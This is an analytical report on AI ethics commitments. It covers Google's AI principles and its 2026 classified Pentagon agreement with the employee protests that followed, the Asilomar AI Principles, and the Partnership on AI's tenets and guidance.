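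Google also applies its Frontier Safety Framework to its most powerful models. The framework sets thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. One threshold concerns a model's ability to manipulate people systematically. When Google released Gemini 3, it published how it had tested the model against these levels and why it judged the model safe to release.

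The AGI Futures Council sits above these reviews and is made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises management and the board on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The report describes the council as a source of recommendations and does not suggest that it can block a launch.

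The report contains almost nothing on bias, one of the four questions. Google gives no results of any test for unfair treatment of groups, though its principles still mention the subject. The most relevant item is a project to bring eye screening to Aboriginal communities in rural Australia, which concerns access to a product rather than whether the product treats people equally.

Google writes more about transparency than about explainability. Besides model cards, it describes SynthID, an invisible watermark that it puts into images, text, audio and video made by its AI, and a tool people can use to check for the watermark. Google is also studying with the British government's AI Security Institute whether researchers can learn how a model reaches its answers by following its written reasoning. None of these measures would give a person affected by a particular decision the reason for it.

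Google gives users more control over their data and over what its AI does than its principles now require. People who use its "Personal Intelligence" feature choose whether to connect sources of personal data, can chat without personalisation, and can have their activity deleted automatically. The feature therefore provides notice and consent, a year after Google stopped promising them. Users also have to confirm before Google's AI agent in the Chrome browser makes a payment or posts on social media.

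Accountability is almost entirely internal, although Google gives the AI Security Institute early access to models, and firms such as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode have assessed them. Google also pays independent researchers who find security flaws. This is more outside scrutiny than IBM described for its ethics board, but it concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and manipulation. Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether launch reviewers took the principles seriously, because Google does not say how many launches they delayed, changed or refused.

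In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on AI, then dissolved it within ten days after employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Two months later, *Google's principles on AI* (2019), a blog post summarising the 2018 text, referred to the "ethics board disaster" without explaining it. The council was purely advisory, so Google could have ignored it even if it had survived. The AGI Futures Council avoids the problem of choosing outsiders by drawing only on Google's management and Alphabet's directors.

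Some evidence suggests that internal review can stop a military project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. In an article that Turner quotes, Bloomberg reported seeing records that referred to an ethics review before the withdrawal. Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". The review may well have led to the withdrawal, but Google did not say so publicly.

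### The Pentagon deal of April 2026

By then Google was already a large military supplier. Contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to build prototypes for the armed forces. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini. Google's progress report, published two months later, discusses floods and eye disease but not military customers.

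Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". On 27 April, Google signed an agreement for classified work.

Google has not published its classified AI agreement with the Pentagon, and much of what people believe about it comes from The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* pointed out that the best-known phrase, "any lawful government purpose", rested on a single anonymous source. Fewer facts are confirmed. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations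 Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Pentagon named Google on 1 May among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

| Reported term | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified networks | Confirmed: the department's announcement |
| Google provides access through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to a model | Confirmed: Google's spokesperson |
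| Use for "any lawful government purpose" | Anonymous source; a named Pentagon official has described the deals in similar words |
| Without "appropriate human oversight and control", the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home | Unpublished contract wording, as The Information reported it |
| Google must help to adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | The Information's report |
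| Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions | The Information's report |

The official was Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Turner quotes him describing the companies, including Google, as supporting the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". His remarks make the anonymous source's account much more credible, but they are not the text of a contract and do not confirm the terms about filters and vetoes.

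The early reports also said the deal had no restrictions on surveillance or weapons, which later reports corrected. Whether the correction matters depends on what "should not" means in the agreement. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's terms lack even the guarantee on domestic surveillance that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain. He also read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Both were judging from extracts, and Bullock added that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its guarantees.

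Turner doubts that Google can watch what the Pentagon does with its models the way it can with ordinary customers, although the term "API access" may suggest that it can. Turner guesses that the models run on military computers with no connection to Google. This is plausible, because Google had announced in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini at the "Top Secret" level on equipment cut off from outside networks.

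If the reported terms are accurate, it is hard to see how Google can follow even its 2025 principles under this agreement. Turner asks how the company can weigh benefits against risks without knowing what the military is doing with the model. Google could answer that it weighs the contract as a whole, much as a carmaker selling trucks to an army does not review every journey. But Google also says it implements "appropriate human oversight", and here the Pentagon would provide that oversight.

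The 2018 text might not have prevented the deal either. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and in 2018 Google had listed "general-purpose tools" as a factor in judging uses. But the exclusion also covered technologies whose "implementation" facilitates injury, which would include a targeting system built on Gemini, so Google would at least have needed some assurance that nobody would build one.

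### The employees' response

Well before the signing, about 250 employees had petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed certain "red lines", and Turner had written a 25-page alternative. Turner's draft would have required human control over each use of force and banned profiling people who were not under investigation. A seven-person review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year if it overrode that advice. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the draft. Turner says they passed it to junior colleagues and never gave an answer.

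On the day of the signing, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. The number of signatories soon passed 600, and a week later one researcher told Nolan it had reached about a thousand. In Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), the signatories warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". According to Quartz (2026), they argued that harmful uses on classified networks could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board with employees on it.

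Google did not give way this time. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments" for many years, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). He did not directly confirm that the contract existed. He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", a quotation that *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) credits to the Financial Times. The 2025 blog post used the same reasoning. Walker's argument defends working with the military, but the employees who wrote the letter opposed only classified work, and the argument does not address their point that nobody at Google could see how the military used the models.

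Several things had changed since Maven. One of those who resigned in 2018 told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. The missing exclusions probably mattered less than these pressures, but they made the protest harder to argue because employees in 2026 had to ask for a new written promise rather than hold Google to an existing one, as they could in 2018 once the company had made it.

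Some employees left. Turner quit on 9 June, according to Turner's account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned the same month. Collins (2026) reported the resignation in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In the resignation letter, quoted by People Matters, Mayrhofer hoped that management would find its moral compass again. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer also at DeepMind, resigned on 20 October.

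*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military and no longer believed that the company's technology would do more good than harm. Jeff Dean had also left by August, but Turner says in a note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

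The four named resignations are fewer than the 13 or more over Maven, but the true number may be higher. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a report by the BBC, which spoke to other employees who had left or were leaving. Some said their contracts forbid them to criticise Google in public, and Liguori said her ban is for life. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. It also said it checks public-sector contracts for "compliance with our acceptable use policies and AI principles".

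## The Asilomar AI Principles

Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean of Google signed the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the institute said it hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", and did not present them as rules.

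### How the Institute made the list

The Future of Life Institute wrote the first draft of the principles by looking for overlaps between existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then revised it heavily after surveying participants. At Asilomar, small groups added new principles and wrote competing versions of several others. The final survey therefore covered every version, and the final list included only those with at least 90% support.

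A threshold that high gives a small minority a veto. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. If all of them answered, 16 objectors could block a principle. *Beneficial AI 2017*, by the Institute's head of communications (Conn, 2017), lists at least a dozen attendees from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, including Kent Walker, who would defend Google's Pentagon deal nine years later. They would have needed only a few allies to block something Google disliked, though nothing suggests that they voted together. My guess would be wrong if the rejected versions were mild, but the Institute's account does not include them.

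Vague wording also helps a principle reach 90% support, because people who disagree can each read it their own way. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite being "a little bit torn". In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he complained about the wording of many principles and said that the list did not show which ones mattered most. Asked about the principle on catastrophic risks, he replied "How could I disagree?" but then doubted its premise.

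Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's account, calls most of the principles "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise and others became very invested in it. The account also credits the conference with convincing everyone that everyone valued research on AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

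The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as invite-only. The guests in 2017 included Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis, all of whom now run leading AI companies or laboratories. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union sent speakers, but researchers and technology executives far outnumbered civil society representatives. Most participants were American or European. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu spoke on a panel, but according to Slate Star Codex the participants realised that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, a problem for a group hoping to prevent an international arms race. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, single out the list for critical examination partly because so many of its signatories are wealthy and powerful.

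### The 23 principles and the four questions

| Group | Subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Research issues (1–5) | Beneficial goals; research funding; links with policy makers; research culture; race avoidance |
| Ethics and values (6–18) | Safety; failure transparency; judicial transparency; responsibility; value alignment; human values; personal privacy; liberty and privacy; shared benefit; shared prosperity; human control; non-subversion of civic processes; avoiding an AI arms race |
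| Longer-term issues (19–23) | Caution about AI's limits; importance; catastrophic risks; recursive self-improvement; the common good |

Two principles deal with explanations. If a system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why" (principle 7, "failure transparency"). An autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority" (principle 8, "judicial transparency"). No principle requires an explanation when a system has caused no harm and is not involved in judicial decisions.

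Principle 7 seems to apply to the loan applicant whom a bank refused because of someone else's missed payments, since the mistake harmed the applicant. But the applicant needs the explanation to discover the mistake. The principle also doesn't specify who should be able to find the cause, so a bank whose engineers could trace the error would satisfy it even if they told nobody.

Of the principles on the list, principle 8 comes closest to a requirement that an outsider can check, because someone has to be able to audit the explanation. But the list doesn't define "satisfactory", and the explanation goes to an authority rather than to the defendant. Slate Star Codex illustrates the participants' worries about opaque systems with a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody knows. In much of the United States, parole boards rather than courts make that decision, so principle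 8 might not cover the case.

No principle mentions bias or discrimination. Principle 11 comes closest, saying that AI should be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The word "fair" occurs once, in a research question about making legal systems "more fair and efficient". The participants knew about the problem. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research spoke on the panel about AI and law, and the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists data discrimination among her subjects. Perhaps participants thought that "rights" covered bias, or perhaps no wording reached 90% agreement.

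Principle 12 says that people should have "the right to access, manage and control the data they generate", which goes further than IBM's list from the same month, which recognised only what its clients owned. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, told the Institute that this right was "absolutely crucial". It is unclear whether a credit score, which a bank calculates, counts as data that the applicant generates. Principle 13 adds that applying AI to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". The word "perceived" means that a camera that makes people afraid to join a protest would count, even if nobody watched the footage, though the principle rules out only unreasonable restrictions.

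The Asilomar principles are weak on accountability. Principle 9 calls designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape them, but it doesn't make them answerable to anyone. Principle 16 says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", without saying which humans. A bank manager who lets software decide every loan has made that choice for the applicants. The list also has no principle on redress, so a refused applicant cannot use it to ask for a review.

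*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that, without more openness about AI, the public "has to trust technology elites" to follow the principles and settle their ambiguities reasonably.

### Races, catastrophe and superintelligence

The last group of principles has no close counterpart in the other short lists. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The worry is that AI systems could design successively better ones faster than people could check the results. Principle 23 says that superintelligence,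 meaning AI far more capable than people, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

Principles 21 and 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are also worded more firmly than most of the others. Nearly every principle uses "should", and only three, including these two, use "must".

Two earlier principles concern races. Under principle 5, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". If two laboratories are close to the same breakthrough and the winner takes most of the rewards, each has a reason to skip tests that would slow it down, even if both would prefer to be careful. Under principle 18, "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Weld also hoped to see one avoided, but objected that the principle lacked "any operational form". Each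 participant in a race can claim that it is only responding to the others, so it is hard to say who has broken the principle.

Weld's larger objection was to the emphasis on superhuman AI. Weld agreed with Principle 19 that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. That concern would be "a distraction" from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Weld also argued that harm depends more on a system's power to act than on its intelligence. An automated trading program at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while DeepMind's far more intelligent AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could not hurt anyone.

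Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the opposite view of principle 19. In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that cryptographers plan for the worst case and that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable". If that assumption turned out to be wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape".

This does not quite answer Weld's complaint about the resources that preparation would use. Money and attention spent on superintelligence are not available for unemployment, so we would not be in such great shape if the danger never came. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that even a small probability of an existential disaster matters a great deal once you multiply it by the number of people it would affect. That could justify giving superintelligence priority, but it depends on how small the probability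 is, and neither Weld nor Yampolskiy gave a number.

Governments have since taken up recursive self-improvement, which counts against Weld's view that it could wait. In September 2026 the Institute called for immediate limits on companies' use of it, in response to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling the most advanced models. But Weld was right that the conference had neglected a more immediate subject, explainable machine learning. Weld wanted more discussion of it so that a doctor could ask a medical system "Why?" and people could check whether a robot had understood what they wanted. A stronger principle on explanations would therefore have served people concerned with either near-term or long-term risks.

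### Signatures and California's endorsement

CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017, and the Institute's page now shows 5,720.

California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in 2018. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls this "legislation", but the resolution only expressed support, and the same article says that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member behind the resolution, said that it would help to "reinforce California's competitive edge", which fits poorly with the principles' warning against racing.

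A nearly identical resolution in 2023 was not a second endorsement, though people sometimes cite it as one. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, and that the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, the last action listed.

*ACR 96* (2023), the analysis that lawmakers received from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests that such votes mean little and that endorsing principles was much easier than passing a law. The resolution's sponsor credited the principles with including "fairness", which they do not mention. No organisation had registered support or opposition. The analysis also notes that two bills that would have had legal force, one on automated decision tools and one creating a state AI office to reduce bias, had stalled in committee that year.

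### The Institute's turn to binding limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute went beyond principles with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. During the pause, the laboratories would draw up safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Outsiders could check whether laboratories had complied with this request, unlike the race-avoidance principle. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

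The Future of Life Institute then turned to governments. Its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) asked for audits and licences that would make developers prove their systems suitable for release. The Institute's *UK AI Safety Summit*, written for the international summit in Britain that November, recommended "hard law" because "experience has shown that we cannot trust them to self-regulate".

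The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Any developer could claim to meet Principle 23's condition, which concerned the purpose of superintelligence, but the 2025 conditions require the agreement of scientists and the public. The statement has more than 106,000 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter, so the Institute has gained signatories as its demands have become stricter.

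Max Tegmark, the Institute's founder and chair, applied the same reasoning to weapons in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing fully autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance. But he said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to ban fully autonomous weapons. The Asilomar principle on these weapons was only that people should avoid an arms race in them.

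### Race avoidance and the signatories' companies

Musk explained the difficulty with principle 5 within months of the conference. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as saying that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who races "will crush you". Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and then launched an AI company, xAI, whose stated aim was to help prevent human extinction, as Fortune (2023) reported that July. These actions are consistent with believing that all companies should slow down together but that any company slowing down alone would lose to its competitors.

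The Pentagon dispute of 2026 put two signatories' companies in roughly this position. xAI and OpenAI agreed to Pentagon contracts while Anthropic held out, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Google, where Hassabis runs the AI laboratory, signed its classified agreement in April, and each company that accepted made Anthropic easier to replace.

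Whether this broke principle 5 depends on whether limits on military use are "safety standards". Tegmark's statement that current AI is too unpredictable for such high stakes is a reason to think they are. If so, active cooperation would have meant something like offering the Pentagon common terms, but the companies made separate deals. Competition law might have made a joint refusal risky, though, and the principle doesn't address that.

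Even Anthropic, the company that refused, did not reject the idea of an international contest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and pointed out that Anthropic had been first to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei attended the conference, but that does not prove he signed the list.

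## The tenets of the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI wrote its eight tenets for its own members. It has a staff, a budget and a board that decides who may join, so it can check whether the tenets are followed much more easily than anyone can check on the Asilomar principles, whose signatories did not join an organization by signing. The Partnership has followed up on some of its later guidance, but there is no sign that it has ever done so with the tenets.

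### From five companies to more than 150 partners

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016 as a non-profit that would improve public understanding of AI and recommend best practices. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) quotes Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, who expected the conversation to "improve customer trust and benefit society".

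The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Six non-profit directors therefore joined the six from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and DeepMind (which share a seat). *Transparency and Governance* now also describes the Partnership as created by technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions together. This is an exaggeration, because the Partnership's own anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, credits five companies with founding it.

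Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, repeated the founders' 2016 no-lobbying statement to a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), but added that the Partnership meant to be "a resource to policymakers". It has since asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers, opposed a risk-scoring tool in American prisons and contributed to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. These activities may not be lobbying in the legal sense, but they show that the Partnership has not stayed out of policy, as some might have expected from the 2016 statement.

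Lyons also told the subcommittee that the Partnership was preparing support for civil society groups, because they often take part as volunteers. By April 2019 more than half of its 80 members were non-profits, including Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. The Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists none of those three as partners, though it does list the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Future of Life Institute. The list does not show why the three left. Anthropic is not on it either. By July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners.

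### The eight tenets

Members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the eight statements in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*.

| Tenet | Subject | How members commit themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI that benefits and empowers as many people as possible | "We will seek to ensure" |
| 2 | Educating the public and listening to it | "We will educate and listen" |
| 3 | Open research and dialogue on AI's implications | "We are committed to" |
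| 4 | Accountability of AI research and development | "We believe" |
| 5 | Involving the business community | "We will engage with" |
| 6 | Maximising benefits and addressing challenges, including privacy, reliability and human rights | "We will work to" |
| 7 | Understandable AI systems | "We believe" |
| 8 | Cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | "We strive to create" |

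Only tenets 4 and 7, on accountability and explainability, begin with a statement of belief. In the other six, members at least commit to doing something or trying to.

Under tenet 4, members believe that AI research and development should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". If a bank's software turns down an applicant, the stakeholders presumably include the applicant, the bank's shareholders, its regulator and the software's supplier. Accountability to so many people at once is hard to distinguish from no accountability. The tenet contains no procedure that any of them could use to make the bank answer, and no tenet covers redress.

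Tenet 7 is that AI systems should be "understandable and interpretable by people, for purposes of explaining the technology". A bank could satisfy this by publishing a clear guide to how its credit-scoring software works, without ever telling an applicant that they were refused because of two missed payments. On a more generous reading, "explaining the technology" includes explaining what it did in a particular case, but even then the tenet would not require the bank to give the applicant a reason.

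Tenet 6 includes "working to protect the privacy and security of individuals". This covers the hospital patients whom IBM's 2018 promises to its clients left out, but the tenet does not mention consent, ownership or the purposes for which a company may use data. Members also commit to opposing any AI that would "violate international conventions or human rights", which is the firmest commitment in the tenets. Google made a similar promise about its own products in 2018, dropped it in February 2025, and was still a partner that year. Dropping the promise did not breach tenet 6, because Google could still oppose such technologies without it.

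The tenets mention neither bias nor fairness, although the founders had both in mind. GeekWire quoted the founding press release, which listed "ethics, fairness, and inclusivity" first among the research topics, and a statement by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz that mentioned bias. Lyons's testimony described how biased systems can shut groups of people out of financial services, jobs and education. Making fairness a research topic rather than a commitment is defensible, because companies and their critics can study bias together without first agreeing on what fairness requires. But it also means that joining does not commit a company to do anything about bias in its own products.

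The tenets probably do not bind anyone today. They appear on an archived version of the Partnership's website, but its *About Us* page lists a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion) and no tenets. The 2025 annual report still refers to "the tenets that guide us", so the Partnership does not seem to have repealed them. Its published membership terms require the board's approval and, from companies, a yearly contribution, but mention neither the tenets nor any penalty for ignoring them. There is no public sign that the Partnership has ever sanctioned a member, and doing so would be hard because the present wording only requires members to "endeavor" to uphold the tenets.

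### Where the detail went

The Partnership put its more specific demands into later guidance, most of it about one kind of AI at a time.

In April 2019 the Partnership published its first research report, the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, about software that helps courts predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. It set ten requirements and called them "largely unfulfilled". The first is that training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records, for example, reflect police activity as well as defendants' behaviour, so a tool trained on them may overrate the danger from people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The Partnership also wanted toolmakers to measure and reduce bias, which it defined as predictions that are systematically too high or too low for particular groups. It said that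 tools should show how uncertain their predictions are, and that independent researchers should be able to review both the tools and their data.

Outsiders could check many of these requirements, unlike any of the tenets. But the requirements apply to the makers of the tools and the governments that use them, and they do not oblige members as such to do anything. The Partnership warned against reading the report as the view of "any specific member", although 30 to 40 partners had contributed. According to VentureBeat's *Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*, the report named no companies, and Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, declined to identify the contributors. The nearest thing to a compliance report is Xiang's statement that no available tool met the requirements.

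The Partnership's ABOUT ML project asks organisations to keep standard records of how they build AI systems. These records serve transparency more than explainability. The Partnership published a reference document in 2021 and then ran pilots with the United Nations' humanitarian office, the financial software company Intuit, and Biologit. According to the Partnership's *2024 Annual Report*, a report on each pilot has been published. Members do not have to adopt the method. Of the three pilot organisations, only Intuit appears in the 2025 list of partners.

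The Partnership has asked more of the organisations that support *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, launched in February 2023, than of any others. Synthetic media are images, sound and video that someone has generated or altered, usually with AI. The framework calls for informed consent from the people depicted and for disclosure that the material is synthetic. Disclosure can be direct, such as a visible label, or indirect, such as a watermark that software can detect. Joining the framework is optional, even for Partnership members, but supporters must take part in meetings and contribute "a yearly case example or analysis".

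Each of the 18 supporters delivered one case study, so the yearly duty seems to have become a single one. Ten appeared in March 2024, five that November and three in a "final round" in 2025. The supporters wrote about themselves and chose which problem to describe. The Partnership compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws", although courts do enforce constitutions, and says that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations".

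Some of the case studies are still informative. The Canadian broadcaster CBC explained why it decided not to use AI to hide a source's identity. Meta described how creators objected when it put a "made with AI" label on pictures they had only touched up. Meta changed its approach because of the complaints, not the framework. The Partnership's Claire Leibowicz said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when developing their policies.

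In October 2023 the Partnership released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are systems trained on broad data that other products can build on, such as the models behind chatbots. A company enters its type of model and release plan and gets a list of "baseline" practices, which are suggested minimums, and "recommended" ones that go further. The baseline for a specialised model released openly, for example, includes testing for fairness and interpretability, reducing bias in the training data, and publishing the company's test methods and results. The guidance fills the gap on bias that the tenets left. A 2024 version extended it to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

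The Partnership on AI (2023) called the guidance "guidelines for voluntary action", so members need not follow it. But the Partnership does report on how companies are doing with part of it. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 companies and institutes document the effects of their models. It covers four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13, seven of which were partners in 2025.

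The Partnership found that a few leaders had made progress, especially in publishing how people use their models, while the others had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The public still does not know how common serious harms are. This assessment is a real check by someone other than the companies, and the best work the Partnership has done. However, all four practices concern what companies disclose after a release, so a company could do well on them without testing a model for fairness. In its summary, the Partnership also grades "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field" as groups rather than grading each company.

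### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be "a first step".

In its letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play". It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to the results of seeking consensus among members with "radically differing views". Access Now wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership could not adopt them.

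In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons answered that changing an industry takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons saw early results in "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. Other examples came from the work on fairness and transparency, but Lyons would not name all the companies involved. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

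This is a weak answer to the charge that companies had not changed. Entering a contest does not change how a company treats the people its products affect, and nobody can check improvements at companies that Lyons would not name. The point about time is better, because Access Now had stayed for about a year, while Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on the sourcing of data work in 2022, according to the anniversary timeline, and the synthetic media case studies came later.

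Judging by facial recognition, Access Now was probably right to leave the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for bans, and all five were members. They had all accepted a tenet against AI that violates human rights, but they disagreed about whether facial recognition did so. Because the Partnership needed both sides, it could publish an educational guide to the technology, as it did, but could hardly call for a ban. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police in June 2020, during the largest protests in American history. Outside pressure seems to have achieved more there than membership had.

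### Taking money from the companies it guides

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy provided 47%. Banks such as JPMorganChase and Capital One are also partners, so not all of the corporate money comes from AI developers. The Partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project, and it keeps directors out of decisions about the findings of individual projects.

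These are sensible safeguards against a company that wants to change a report, but they do less to stop a company from preventing one, because the board still approves the overall research strategy and a funder can stop giving. The Partnership's record up to 2020 is consistent with this worry. It took a firm stand against risk scores in courts and prisons, which governments use, but none on facial recognition, which its funders sold. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, though it had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

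But the money may not be the main cause. Even if foundations had paid for everything, Amazon and Microsoft would still have been members, and there would still have been no consensus on facial recognition. The companies' presence is also the main argument for the Partnership, because they hold the information and make the decisions. Outside critics could not have got 18 organisations to write up their own difficulties with synthetic media. The Partnership also says conversations at its 2019 members' meeting inspired the coalition behind C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from. Unlike the tenets, that standard lets software check whether a file complies.

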